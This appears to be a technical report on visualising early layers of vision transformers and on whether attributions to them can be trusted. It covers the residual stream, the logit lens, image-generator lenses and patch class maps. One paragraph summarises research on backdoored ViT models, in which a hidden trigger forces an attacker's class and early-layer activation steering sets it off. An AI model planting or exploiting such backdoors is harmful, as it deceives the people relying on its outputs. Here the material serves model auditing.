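# Early layers of vision transformers: why they are hard to visualise, and whether attributions to them can be trusted

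## Vision transformers, their layers, and what it means to visualise one

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that treats an image as a sequence of small square patches, much as a language model treats a text as a sequence of words. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the design, which adapts the transformer, an architecture from machine translation, with as few changes as possible. Given enough training images (14 million to 300 million), it came close to or beat the best convolutional networks, then the dominant family in computer vision. Vision transformers now serve as image classifiers, as the image encoders of chatbots that accept pictures, and as the image half of contrastive models such as CLIP, which learn to give a picture and its caption similar vectors.

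A trained vision transformer is a very large set of unlabelled numbers. Visualising one of its layers means turning the numbers the layer produces for an image into something a person can look at or read.

### Following one image through the network

Gosthipaty and Paul (2022), in *Investigating Vision Transformer representations*, gave a photograph to ViT-B/16, a common model with 12 layers ("B" stands for Base, and 16 is the width of a patch in pixels), which labelled it "toucan". The photograph was 224 pixels on each side, so it divided into a grid of 14 by 14, or 196, patches. A patch of 16 by 16 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, comes to 768 numbers. The network multiplies these by a matrix learned in training, and the product, again 768 numbers long, is the patch embedding. The network then adds a position embedding, a learned vector that differs for each place in the grid.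 Attention ignores order, so without this addition the network could not distinguish a beak at the top left from one at the bottom right. The sum is the patch token, the vector that the network keeps for that patch and updates at every layer.

The class token is one more vector, added to the 196 patch vectors. It starts out the same for every image and gathers information from the patches as it passes through the layers.

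Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block. The attention block of ViT-B/16 contains 12 heads that work in parallel. For every token, a head compares a "query" vector computed from that token with a "key" vector computed from each of the 197 tokens, converts the similarities into weights that add up to one, and uses them to blend information from all the tokens. Attention is the only step that moves information between patches. The feed-forward block, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), processes each token separately. It expands the token's vector to 3,072 numbers, applies a non-linear function and reduces the result back to 768. After layer 12, the output head converts the class token into a score for every class (1,000 in the standard ImageNet dataset), without using the last layer's patch tokens.

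Larger versions differ mainly in size. ViT-Large has 24 layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers, while ViT-Huge has 32 layers and vectors of 1,280. In this report, "early layers" means roughly the first third, such as layers 1 to 4 in a 12-layer model or 1 to 8 in a 24-layer model.

### Why an early vector is as long as a final one and means something else

Both blocks add their output to the vector that came in; they do not replace it. Takatsuki, Joseph and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Vision Transformers*, write the update for one layer in two lines:

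x_mid = x_pre + Σ h(x_pre), with the sum running over the heads h of the layer

x_post = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

x_pre is the vector that enters the layer, and x_post is the vector that enters the next. The formula leaves out the rescaling that each block first applies to its input. The running total is called the residual stream, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines as the original embedding plus the output of all previous layers. In ViT-B/16, each layer makes 13 additions to each token, one from each head and one from the MLP. A patch token is therefore its embedding plus 52 additions after layer 4, and its embedding plus 156 after layer 12, the last.

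All these vectors have 768 numbers because only vectors of equal length can be added. But the same pattern of numbers may not mean the same thing after layer 4 as after layer 12. After layer 4, two thirds of the additions are still to come, and the output head was trained only on the complete sum. Later layers may also remove information. Elhage and colleagues, who studied language models, describe the stream as a channel with limited capacity. Information that a layer adds along certain directions of the vector space stays there until another layer cancels it by adding its negative, and they saw hints of heads and neurons that do this. A direction that holds a patch's colour early on could therefore hold something else by the end.

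They also point out that the stream has no privileged basis: if one rotated every matrix that touches it in the same way, the model would behave exactly as before. What carries meaning is a direction in the space, and the 300th number of a vector need not stand for anything by itself. (In trained models some axes do turn out to be slightly special, as *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) notes.)

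In *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025) measured the angle between a token's vector at one layer and the same token's vector at every other layer. The vectors pointed in similar directions within a few runs of consecutive layers, but much less so between runs. In DINOv2-B, a 12-layer model trained on unlabelled images, swapping layers within a run had little effect on accuracy, while swapping layers between runs made it collapse.

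*Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) found that the early and late layers of a vision transformer resemble each other far more than those of a ResNet, a standard convolutional network. This similarity does not guarantee that a fixed matrix such as the output head will work on an early layer. The paper's measure, centred kernel alignment, compares which inputs lie close together in each layer, and its value stays the same if all the vectors in a layer are rotated together. A late layer could therefore keep the early layer's groupings but store them along different directions, in which case the output head would fail on the early layer.

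Raghu and colleagues also compared the size of the vector entering each block with the size of what the block adds to it. In a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet, blocks in the first half of the network add relatively little to the class token and much more to the patch tokens, and this reverses in the second half. A tool that uses only the class token will therefore show little in the early layers, even if the patch tokens hold a lot.

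### Input-side and output-side methods

Input-side methods work back from the layer to the image. A researcher can collect the photographs that activate a unit most, generate an artificial image that activates it even more, or reconstruct the original picture from the layer's vectors. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) kept a single activation, set all others in its layer to zero, and ran the network's operations in reverse down to the pixels. This showed which part of the photograph had caused the activation.

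Output-side methods work forward from a layer, treating it as if it were the last one and converting its vectors into the model's kind of output, such as class scores or words, or into a picture if an image generator is attached. *PatchLens* (2026) describes the result as what the model would predict if it had to stop at that layer, and warns that the model does not necessarily go on to use it. The simplest such tool, the logit lens, applies the model's own output head to the intermediate vectors. Joseph points out in *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems* that this amounts to deleting every layer between the chosen one and the output head.

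The two approaches can give different results for the same layer without either being wrong. Suppose a unit responds to green patches. The photographs that activate it will make this obvious, but the class scores may look like noise, because green alone hardly favours a frog over a cucumber.

A visualisation is *semantic* if it corresponds to something people name, such as a dog or a dog's ear, as opposed to an edge, a colour or a position. It is *faithful* if it agrees with what the network holds or does, as checked by an independent measurement or intervention. A sharp picture of a dog that comes more from an image generator than from the layer being visualised is semantic but unfaithful. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) give an example of a check of faithfulness in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. They found the directions that their lens for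 language models relied on most, and removing those directions from the model itself tended to make the model's output worse as well.

An *attribution* is a score for how much a part of the input or of the network contributed to an output, for instance how much layer 3 of 12 contributed to "toucan". Computing one doesn't require visualising the component, since one can measure the effect of removing a head without knowing what the head represents. But one must choose which effect to measure. The *direct effect* of a component is what it adds to the output through the residual stream alone, with later blocks held fixed. The *total effect* is how much the output changes when one alters the component and lets all later blocks respond. Early layers have the most blocks after them, so their direct and total effects can differ the most.

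Early layers matter to anyone auditing a model because a planted fault can sit there. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) studied ViT-B/16 models with a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model choose the attacker's class whenever a trigger pattern appears in the image. For triggers with a fixed pattern, they could set off the backdoor on clean images by adding the average change the trigger causes in the activations to all tokens in the earliest of the 12 layers. Adding it to the class token alone generally had no effect until later layers.

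### Easy in convolutional networks, hard in transformers

The first layers of a convolutional network are the easiest to visualise. The network slides small filters across the image, and the first-layer filters can be printed as tiny pictures that show edges and patches of colour. Zeiler and Fergus noted that visualisation had mostly stopped at that layer, because it was the only one where a unit could be projected back to pixels. Their own method showed corners and combinations of edge and colour in layer 2 of an eight-layer network, textures such as mesh in layer 3, and whole keyboards and dogs in layer 5. When output-side tools are applied to transformers, the early layers are harder to visualise than the later ones. In *The Explainability Illusion*, Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026) applied the class head of ViT-B/16, which has 12 layers, to its patch tokens and found that the scores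 separated the object from its background in later layers but not in early ones. Takatsuki and colleagues fed the intermediate vectors of a 48-layer CLIP encoder to an image generator, and the pictures began to resemble the input only around layer 30.

Some of this may come from the architecture. An early convolutional filter covers only a small neighbourhood, too small to contain a whole object, so a convolutional network has to build up from local detail to whole scenes. In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) stress that a vision transformer doesn't have to follow this order, because its attention spans the full image from layer 1. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some heads in the lowest layers attend to most of the image, while others stay close to their own patch. When Raghu and colleagues compared layers between the two architectures, the lower half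 of a ResNet's 60 layers resembled roughly the lowest quarter of the transformer's, so a transformer may move beyond detecting edges at an earlier layer.

But the historical comparison changes both the network and the method, because the classic pictures of convolutional networks came from input-side methods, while the blank pictures of transformers come from output-side methods. When researchers have used input-side methods on vision transformers, the early layers have looked similar to those of convolutional networks. Gosthipaty and Paul visualised the matrix that produces the patch embeddings in ViT-B/16 and saw a "stark similarity" to convolutional filters. Dorszewski and colleagues labelled neurons in four 12-layer vision transformers according to the images that excited them most. Colours were the main category in layer 1 of all four (in one model, 19 neurons there got the label "green")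 and had almost disappeared by layer 12, where objects, plants and animals were far more common. This is close to what Zeiler and Fergus saw, so the output-side methods may well be the reason the transformer pictures are blank.

### Three explanations for a blank picture

When a tool shows nothing recognisable in an early layer, there are three possible explanations, and more than one can apply to the same layer.

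**The information is absent.** Early layers are the closest to the pixels, and in ViT-B/16 the patch embedding turns 768 numbers into 768 numbers, so its shape does not force it to lose anything. (In ViT-L/32, with patches 32 pixels wide, it reduces 3,072 numbers to 1,024.) But an early layer may well lack information that the network has not yet computed. For example, it may represent all of a toucan's pixels but nothing that sets toucans apart from other birds. In that case, other tools should also fail to tell toucans from other birds at that layer, including a probe, which is a small model trained to predict a known property from the layer's vectors.

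**The information is present in a form the tool cannot decode.** In the language model GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens produced no sensible predictions before layer 21 of 32. Belrose and colleagues then trained a simple translation for each layer, from that layer's directions to those the output head uses, and got plausible predictions from the same vectors. *LatentLens* (2026) reports a similar gap for image tokens inside language models. The logit lens made fewer than a quarter of them interpretable in the lower layers, and a different lens did consistently better. A trained tool may pick up on something in the vectors that the model never uses, so this sort of success still calls for an intervention on the model.

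**The information is readable but has no everyday name.** *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes 15 neurons in an early layer of the convolutional network InceptionV1 that respond to fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other. Nobody had expected to find these neurons, and no list of object classes has a word for them, though they are easy to describe once seen. Output-side tools are poorly suited to such features because an ImageNet classifier can output only its 1,000 class names. Joseph gives the example of a yellow patch on a goldfinch, which might represent "yellow", "wing", "goldfinch", "bird" or "animal", but the class list has no entry for plain yellow. If this explanation is right, the images that excite a feature should share a visible pattern even when every tool that outputs words fails to identify it. Researchers can look for such patterns with sparse autoencoders,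 trained dictionaries that rewrite a layer's vector as a sum of a few features, and then ask people what they see.

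## Turning intermediate layers into pictures with an image generator

An image generator can draw things that no list of class names covers, such as a yellow patch or a blurred background, so it should reveal more of an early layer than class scores do. The technique that gave blank pictures for CLIP's early layers comes from research on text. *Diffusion Lens* (Toker, Orgad and colleagues, 2024) used it to study how a text-to-image system builds up its representation of a prompt, layer by layer.

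### The Diffusion Lens

A text-to-image system has two main parts. A text encoder, usually a transformer, converts the prompt into one vector per token. A diffusion model then starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture remains, with the encoder's vectors guiding every step. If h^L stands for the vectors after the last layer L, and ln_f for the final layer norm, which rescales them, the picture I is

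I = Diff(ln_f(h^L))

The Diffusion Lens takes the vectors after an earlier layer l, skips all the layers that follow, and otherwise leaves the system as it is:

I = Diff(ln_f(h^l))

Toker and colleagues applied this method at every fourth layer, using four samples of starting noise. The method needs no training because the system already includes the layer norm and the diffusion model.

Without the layer norm, the pictures were meaningless, because vectors in the residual stream change in size as layers add to them, and the diffusion model was trained only on vectors of the size that the layer norm produces. Toker and colleagues prefer the layer norm to a trained translation, which could add information that the layer doesn't hold. But a layer norm barely changes a vector's direction, so the Diffusion Lens can't correct for directions that change between layers, whereas the trained translations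 of Belrose and colleagues can.

### Applying it to an image encoder

Using the lens on a vision transformer requires a generator that makes pictures from an image encoder's output. *Kandinsky* (Razzhigaev, Shakhmatov and colleagues, 2023) describes such a system. Its diffusion model generates pictures from a CLIP image embedding, the single vector that CLIP's image encoder computes for a whole picture. A separate model converts text prompts into image embeddings, but a researcher who starts from a photograph can skip that step.

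Takatsuki and colleagues used Kandinsky 2.2, whose image encoder, CLIP ViT-bigG/14, has 48 layers of 16 heads each. They ran eight ImageNet photographs through the encoder and generated each picture in 25 denoising steps. The pictures began to resemble the photographs (a cup, in one example) around layer 30. The layers are numbered 0 to 47, so this is nearly two thirds of the way through and well past the early layers, which are the first 16. They judged the resemblance by eye on a small sample, so the exact layer matters less than the fact that pictures from many earlier layers did not resemble the photographs.

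Text encoders had given meaningful pictures from layer 0. Takatsuki and colleagues suggest that the difference probably comes from the nature of images and text. But the two experiments also differ in what the generator receives. The generators that Toker and colleagues used take in the vectors of all the tokens in the prompt, even the padding. Kandinsky 2.2 takes in a single vector, and one can trace where that vector comes from:

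- The software documentation, Hugging Face's *Kandinsky 2.2*, lists image embeddings as the only thing that guides the generator. (A second, "negative" embedding describes what the picture should avoid.)
- In the CLIP code, which Hugging Face's *modeling clipPT* reproduces, the image embedding is a projection of a vector named the pooler output.
- The pooler output is the class token from the last layer after a layer norm, as a reply in the forum thread *Last hidden state vs pooler output in CLIPVisionModel* explains.

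Only the class token reaches the generator, so a picture "of layer 8" shows one vector from that layer and leaves out the patch tokens, which belong to particular places in the image. If CLIP ViT-bigG/14 behaves like the ViT-B/16 that Raghu and colleagues measured, the class token is also the one token that changes little in the early layers. Takatsuki and colleagues say that visualising image tokens in future work could help to understand early layers.

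### The Diffusion Steering Lens

The plain lens shows the running total after a layer. Takatsuki and colleagues also wanted to see what each head or MLP contributes, but the plain lens did this badly. When they gave the generator the output of a single head, most of the pictures looked alike and didn't resemble the photograph. Only a few heads near the end produced something recognisable, such as a snake from head 14 of layer 47. This isn't surprising, because by the end of this encoder a token has received 816 additions (17 in each of 48 layers), and one of them looks very little like the sum.

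Their solution, the Diffusion Steering Lens, compares two runs of the encoder:

1. Run the photograph through the encoder and store the output x of the chosen head.
2. Run an image of pure Gaussian noise through it, and store the output of every head and MLP. The chosen head's output in this run is x\*.
3. Repeat the noise run, but replace x\* with x_new = x\* + α(x − x\*), where α is 100.
4. Hold every later head and MLP at the value it had in the noise run.
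5. Let the generator draw a picture from the final vector.

If α were 1, step 3 would insert the photograph's value into the noise run. Setting α to 100 multiplies the difference between the two runs by 100. The pictures were noisy at low values of α and stable at values above 10.

A little algebra makes clear what the generator receives. Let r\* be the class token at the end of the ordinary noise run. Since step 4 keeps everything after the head fixed, the new class token is

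r\* + 100(x − x\*)

where x and x\* now stand for what the head adds to the class token. The final layer norm then removes the overall size of this vector. Once the second term is much larger than r\*, only the direction of x − x\* has any real influence on the picture, which would explain why a higher α stops making a difference. The method therefore comes close to applying the plain lens to x − x\*, the head's response to the photograph minus its response to noise. The subtraction removes whatever the head adds to any image at all. That constant part may well be why the plain lens gave so many similar pictures.

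Steering improved the pictures. Takatsuki and colleagues single out head 4 of layer 36, which the plain lens had missed. With steering, it gave a picture close to that of the whole residual stream. They call such heads "earlier", but only relative to the last few layers, as layer 36 is three quarters of the way through the model.

### Two tests of the steered pictures

To check whether the pictures are faithful, Takatsuki and colleagues intervened on the encoder in two tests. Both use cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction.

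In the first test, Takatsuki and colleagues ablated heads and compared how far the encoder's output moved with how closely each head's picture resembled the input. Ablating heads whose pictures resembled the input more closely tended to move the output further, though this relation was weaker for the plain lens. Some heads with a good picture made little difference when ablated, which they attribute to self-repair, where later components compensate for a missing one. The picture also shows only a head's direct effect, because step 4 freezes everything after it, while ablation lets later blocks respond and so measures the total effect. A head with a blank picture could therefore still matter a great deal.

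In a second, more specific test, Takatsuki and colleagues pasted a flower onto ImageNet photographs, then tried to remove its influence by ablating only the heads whose pictures showed a flower. To choose these heads, they gave each picture to LLaVA-NeXT, a vision-language model, and asked whether its main subject was a clearly visible flower. They ablated the heads whose pictures got a "yes", from the last layer backwards, and tracked whether the output moved towards that for the original photograph.

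They compared this with two ways of choosing heads without pictures. One, modelled on the circuit-finding algorithm ACDC, serves as a best case because it tries out ablations and keeps those that move the output in the right direction, within a set threshold. The other picks heads at random from those that got a "no", matching the number of "yes" heads in each layer, and repeats this 50 times. The heads chosen by picture did almost as well as the best case and consistently better than the random ones. Overlays of a clock, a car, a Santa and a fence gave similar results.

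This is good evidence that a flower in a head's picture is meaningful. Takatsuki and colleagues add that the method succeeded "despite the difficulties of visualizing early-layer contributions", but the test provides little evidence about those layers. If no picture in a layer shows a flower, neither the picture method nor the random baseline ablates anything there, so the layer doesn't affect the comparison. Heads in layer 5 could carry the flower as edges and colours, and the result would be the same.

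### Why early layers give no usable picture

The generator was trained on final embeddings, and an early class token is a different kind of input. In *Generation as Reverse Encoding*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared class tokens across the layers of several frozen encoders. Like Jacobs and colleagues, they found runs of similar layers, mainly an earlier run and a later one. In DINOv3-L, a 24-layer model trained on unlabelled images, the earlier run ends at layer 7 (counting from 0). If CLIP ViT-bigG/14 has a similar break, a generator trained only on the later run should fail on every layer of the earlier one. The change around layer 30 may then partly reflect the class token turning towards its final direction.

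Even a modest mismatch in the generator's input can make its pictures much worse. Razzhigaev and colleagues left out the model that converts text embeddings into image embeddings, and used the text embeddings directly. The Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures and is lower when they match better, rose to 25.92, from between 8 and 10 with a conversion step. The mismatch between layers 8 and 47 is probably larger, because CLIP's training pulls text and image embeddings towards each other, and nothing comparable pulls the two layers together.

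The generator produces a picture even from an input it cannot interpret. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022) introduced unCLIP, the design that Kandinsky follows. unCLIP's training procedure replaced the CLIP embedding with zeros or a fixed learned vector 10% of the time, so the model also learned to generate images without an embedding. This makes it possible to strengthen the embedding's influence when generating images, but it also means the generator can produce plausible pictures that don't depend on the input. A blurry texture or a generic object at layer 5 may be one of these pictures.

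Steering adds another problem because it creates embeddings that no photograph produces, with one head's contribution at a hundred times its usual size and everything else coming from noise. The layer norm brings the vector back to a normal length but leaves these abnormal proportions in place. Takatsuki and colleagues acknowledge that steering may change the content of the representation and that the generator can introduce artefacts.

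The freezing in step 4 is probably the most serious obstacle to visualising early heads. Suppose a head in layer 3 detects a vertical edge and writes this into the token of the patch containing the edge. Only a later attention head can carry that information to the class token, but the method holds every later head at its value from the noise run. What the layer 3 head wrote into the patch tokens therefore has no influence on the picture, at any value of α. The Diffusion Steering Lens can only show what a head writes directly into the class token. Early heads mostly work by passing information to later ones, so for many of them the method would produce a blank picture even if it worked perfectly.

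### What a blank or generic picture is evidence of

A blank picture at layer 8 of 48 shows that this generator doesn't reproduce the photograph from that layer's class token. This is weak evidence that the class token lacks information in the form the last layer uses, and no evidence about the patch tokens.

Other tools also produce blanks for reasons that have little to do with the layer. *Readout Representation* (2025) reconstructed an image from CLIP ViT-L/14 with Deep Image Prior, which adjusts an untrained network until the picture it outputs has the right features. The results were unstable and often a single uniform colour at layers throughout the network. The tool must be causing these blanks, because they also appear in late layers, where CLIP plainly represents the image.

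A recognisable picture is much stronger evidence. The generator's only information about the photograph comes from the vector, so if it draws a cup for a photograph of a cup and a snake for a photograph of a snake, the vector must carry that information. The details are less certain, because the generator can invent them. Shi and colleagues give the example of a decoder, working from an encoder's last layer, that correctly drew a Christmas hat but turned it from grey to red. Such errors matter for early layers because colour is the sort of thing one would want to learn about from them.

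Generating several pictures from the same vector with different starting noise partly separates the vector's contribution from the generator's. Features that stay the same across the pictures probably come from the vector, and those that change come from the generator. Comparing different photographs also helps. If layer 8 gives the same grey texture for a cup and a snake, the texture is a default. If the textures differ consistently, the vector contains something about the image, even though nobody can recognise it.

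A stricter check runs the generated picture back through the encoder and compares its features with the target vector. *Feature Space Analysis by Guided Diffusion Model* (2025) builds this check into the drawing process by guiding the generator towards a picture whose features match the target. In a small experiment with ViT-H/14, its method made three pictures for each of 15 photographs, and the remaining distance between the features was small. For early layers, this is a better standard than resemblance to the photograph, which the first test by Takatsuki and colleagues used. If a layer holds only the average colour of each patch, a faithful picture of it should look like a mosaic. Many different pictures may pass the check, and the differences between them show what the vector does not determine.

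### Generators trained on the layers themselves

The most direct way to find out whether the decoder or the layer is at fault is to train a decoder on that layer. Earlier work has already trained generators on the representation to be visualised. *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About* (2021) trained a diffusion model on the output of a ResNet-50 and got pictures very close to the originals. For vision transformers, *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) paired frozen encoders with trained decoders, and the reconstructions had a better FID than those of SD-VAE, a standard image-compression model.

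FID, however, measures how realistic a set of pictures looks as a whole, so a decoder can get the colour of a hat wrong and still score well. Shi and colleagues report that a decoder of this kind, with 415 million parameters, reached only 18.09 decibels on peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which compares each pixel with the original. PSNR is logarithmic, and every extra 10 decibels means a tenfold smaller squared error. The lost detail is still available in earlier layers of the encoder. *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) improved reconstruction by combining the last several layers, without changing the encoder.

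Two papers from late 2026 compare individual layers of DINOv3-L. In *Super-Resolution in the Right Latent Space*, Lei, Shen and colleagues (2026) fitted a small decoder to each of the model's 24 layers. PSNR fell from 40.95 decibels at the first layer to 28.09 at the last. They fitted each decoder to a few images and tested it on the same ones, so some of this accuracy may come from memorisation. The decline is therefore more trustworthy than the absolute values.

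Shi and colleagues avoid this weakness, because they tested their decoders on ImageNet's validation images. They trained decoders with 89 million parameters on two layers, again counting from 0:

| Layer of DINOv3-L | Position in the network | PSNR on validation images |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8th of 24 | 30.25 dB |
| 23 | last | 19.87 dB |

This difference means that the squared error is about eleven times smaller for the early layer, even though Shi and colleagues compressed each layer 7 patch token from 1,024 numbers to 128 before passing it to the decoder. They found the same trend within the first half of the smaller DINOv3-S, with 30.19 decibels at layer 1, 28.32 at layer 3 and 25.48 at layer 5.

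So in DINOv3, an early layer is easier to turn back into the photograph than a later one, the reverse of what the Diffusion Lens suggests for CLIP. The comparison isn't clean, because the encoders differ and the new decoders are both trained on the layer itself and given the whole grid of patch tokens. It is hard to say how much each of these two changes contributes, although one class token could hardly store this much detail about every part of an image. Training one decoder on the early class tokens of CLIP ViT-bigG/14 and another on its patch tokens would show how much each change matters for that encoder.

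In a sense, the blank pictures are also accurate, because Kandinsky's generator was trained to draw from embeddings in which the object is already explicit, and in an early layer it isn't yet. Lei and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict the ImageNet class from each layer, and its accuracy rose from 6.5% at the first layer to 83.6% at the last. Shi and colleagues found a similar gap when they trained a generator to produce layer 7 vectors from only a class name. The resulting pictures had a poor FID of 15.94, which improved to 1.96 when the generator first produced layer 23 vectors and then derived layer 7 from them. Two photographs of cups may have little in common at an early layer, so the class name is much less informative about that layer than about the last one.

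## Reading image patches with the model's own output layer

The logit lens uses the model's own output head as its classifier, so it needs no image generator and, unlike a linear probe, no training. It also works on patch tokens, which Kandinsky's generator never received, so in principle it could show what the network has computed about each part of an image after layer 3 of 12 as easily as after layer 11.

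### From the next word to the class of a patch

The logit lens gets its name from logits, the raw scores that a network computes before turning them into probabilities. The blogger nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, tried it on GPT-2, a language model whose largest version has 48 layers and vectors of 1,600 numbers. After the last layer, GPT-2 multiplies each token's vector by a matrix W to get a score for each of 50,257 possible next tokens. The lens does the same with the vector h^l from an earlier layer l, usually after the final layer norm LN:

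logits^l = W · LN(h^l)

Middle layers often gave a sensible guess at the next word, but very early layers sometimes gave nonsense. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) calls this failure well established.

The lens works, which is a little surprising because each layer could store its information along different directions. As nostalgebraist points out, two features of transformers make such differences unlikely. Each block adds to the vector it receives, so keeping the existing directions is the easiest thing for it to learn. Training also usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. A trained model can still depart from these tendencies.

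In a vision transformer, the class matrix E takes the place of W. In ViT-B/16 it has 1,000 rows, one per class, of 768 numbers each. If x_i^l is the token of patch i after layer l, then

scores_i^l = E · LN(x_i^l)

This gives every patch 1,000 class scores at every layer. Colouring the 14 by 14 grid by the score for "cat" produces a heat map that supposedly shows where the network represents a cat. CLIP has no list of classes, so researchers project each patch into the space shared with text, using the projection normally applied to the class token. They then measure the cosine similarity between each projected patch and the embedding of a phrase such as "a photo of a cat".

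GPT-2 predicts the next token at every position, so its training applies W to the final vector of every token. ViT-B/16's training applies E to only one vector per image, the class token after layer 12. Using E on a patch token after layer 4 therefore changes the kind of token as well as the layer, and so requires an assumption that the method doesn't need for text.

The head can also be applied to the class token at earlier layers, so that only the layer differs from normal use. Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, did this at each layer of a ViT-B/16 and noted where the correct class first got the highest score. On blurred images, this happened earlier in models fine-tuned on blur than in the original model. But the average probability of the correct class started out about the same in all the models, and it tended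 to become higher in those fine-tuned on the strongest blur only at a middle-to-late layer. This method also can't show whether fine-tuning made the class available earlier or only turned the class token towards the head's directions earlier.

Joseph applied the lens to the patches of a photograph of a cat sitting in a toilet. At the final layer, it labelled the cat patches "cat" and the toilet patches "toilet", although the model was trained with only one label per image. In another photograph, it labelled the centre of a green apple "bagel". The network's prediction for the cat in the first photograph was "dog" just before block 9 and became "cat" only just before block 10. Joseph calls this "emergent segmentation". If it held for vision transformers in general, the patch maps would be an easy way to follow an object through the layers.

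### Class information in patch tokens

The first systematic study of this kind was that of Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*. They treat each row of E as a prototype of its class, and project every token at every layer onto these prototypes. Their measure, class identifiability, depends on how the correct class ranks within one token:

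r = 1 − k / |C|

Here |C| is the number of classes, and k is how many of them score higher than the correct one. A token gets 1 if the correct class scores highest. With 1,000 classes, a token gets 0.9 if 100 classes score higher than the correct one. If the class scores were random, tokens would average about 0.5.

Vilas and colleagues ran seven vision transformers on five validation images per class. After the last block, the correct class scored highest in 60.73% of patch tokens in ViT-B/32, 67.04% in ViT-B/16 and 72.58% in the 24-layer ViT-L/16. The average r rose over the blocks in every model, and rose earlier for patches on the object than for patches of its surroundings. They conclude that patch tokens align with the class prototypes "from early stages of the model". This claim is weaker than it may sound, because an average r of 0.7, though clearly above chance, could mean that 300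 wrong classes outrank the right one in a typical patch, in which case the top-scoring class would look like noise.

They also used ViT-B/32 to test where the class information in the patches comes from. When they stopped patches from attending to one another, the share of patch tokens whose top-ranked class was correct fell from 60.73% to 0.12%, about chance level for 1,000 classes. So almost none of this information comes from a patch's own pixels alone. When they instead cut the attention between patches and the class token, the share did not change.

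A further experiment casts doubt on whether the map shows where the object is. When Vilas and colleagues deleted all the object's patches from the input, the correct class still came first in 38.68% of the surrounding patches, compared with 56.24% when the object was present. A patch of water can evidently score high for "boat" with no boat in the picture, because the two often occur together. When they deleted the surroundings instead, the share of the object's patches in which the correct class came first fell from 71.91% to 44.70%.

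### Objects that score lower than their background

Schaffer and colleagues asked whether objects outscore their backgrounds in vision transformers generally. They used PartImageNet++, a set of photographs with outlines of the objects. Let S be a patch's score for the correct class, and count a patch as part of the object if more than half of its pixels lie inside the outline. Then

S_obj = the average of S over the object's patches

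S_bg = the average of S over all other patches

A = the share of images in which S_obj > S_bg

They call a model *aligned* if A is at least 66.7%, *inverted* if it is below 33.3%, and *unexplainable* in between. For most models they used the patch tokens from the next-to-last layer, because the last layer's patch tokens don't affect the output. DINOv2's classification head uses the average of the last layer's patch tokens as well as the class token, so for DINOv2 they used the last layer.

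| Model | Training data | A | Top-1 accuracy on the same images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | labelled images | 98.4% | 91.2% |
| DeiT-B/16 | labelled images | 92.2% | 95.6% |
| DINOv2-L/14 | unlabelled images, then labels for the head | 63.5% | 92.6% |
| ViT-B/16 (SAM) | labelled images | 6.4% | 92.4% |
| DeiT-S/16 | labelled images | 1.4% | 90.6% |
| SigLIP-B/32 | images with captions | 22.5% | – |
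| CLIP-B/16 | images with captions | 2.0% | – |

In ViT-B/16, the object almost always scores higher than the background, which fits Joseph's pictures. This almost never happens in DeiT-S/16, which belongs to a family of vision transformers designed to need less training data. Its average score was −4.73 for object patches and −0.57 for background patches, so a patch of the dog counts more strongly against the label "dog" than a patch of the lawn does. Yet DeiT-S/16 classifies the photographs about as well as ViT-B/16.

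Neither architecture nor size explains the difference. A ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) had an A of 6.4%, while one trained on the same dataset without it had an A of 98.7%. SAM is a training method that looks for weights that can change slightly with little effect on the loss. Among the DeiT models, the tiny and small versions are inverted and the base version is aligned.

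Contrastive image-text models are far more uniform. All 41 that Schaffer and colleagues list are inverted. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) had already described this in both convolutional and transformer versions of CLIP, in *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, as an "opposite visualization" that favours the background. They and others treated it as a defect to repair. However, in a series of 29 OpenCLIP models, more data and longer training mostly made the inversion stronger, whereas one would expect better training to reduce a defect. For example, A was 13.8% in the ViT-B/16 with the least training and 2.2% in the one with the most.

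The survey rules out several technical explanations:

- **Vector length.** A longer vector gives more extreme scores, but when Schaffer and colleagues compared only directions, A hardly moved (1.3% instead of 1.4% for DeiT-S/16).
- **The contrastive loss.** CLIP's loss compares every image with every caption in a batch. They trained a SigLIP model, whose loss judges each pair separately, and it was inverted too, though less strongly.
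- **The choice of layer.** All the models for which they compared the last two layers stayed in the same category, although the values shifted (from 2.0% to 14.3% for CLIP-B/16).
- **DINOv2's unusual head.** New heads that use only the class token left every DINOv2 model in its category.

A ignores the size of the difference between S_obj and S_bg, and averaging over all images can hide opposite patterns. In the last layer of DINOv2-L/14, for example, the object tended to outscore the background in images of things other than animals, while in images of animals neither clearly tended to score higher. One layer earlier, the background tended to outscore the object in images of animals, and neither tended to score higher in the other images.

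An inverted map still shows where the object is. If the object scores lower than the background in 98% of images, anyone who knows this can flip the colours and locate the object about as well as with ViT-B/16. The risk is assuming the wrong sign, and for a model like DINOv2-L/14 no single sign is right for all classes.

Flipping the map does not help in the early layers, because the scores there do not yet separate the object from its background. This is true of both ViT-B/16 and a 12-layer CLIP model, so their early maps are equally uninformative. In later layers, the object scores higher in ViT-B/16, while the background scores higher in the CLIP model.

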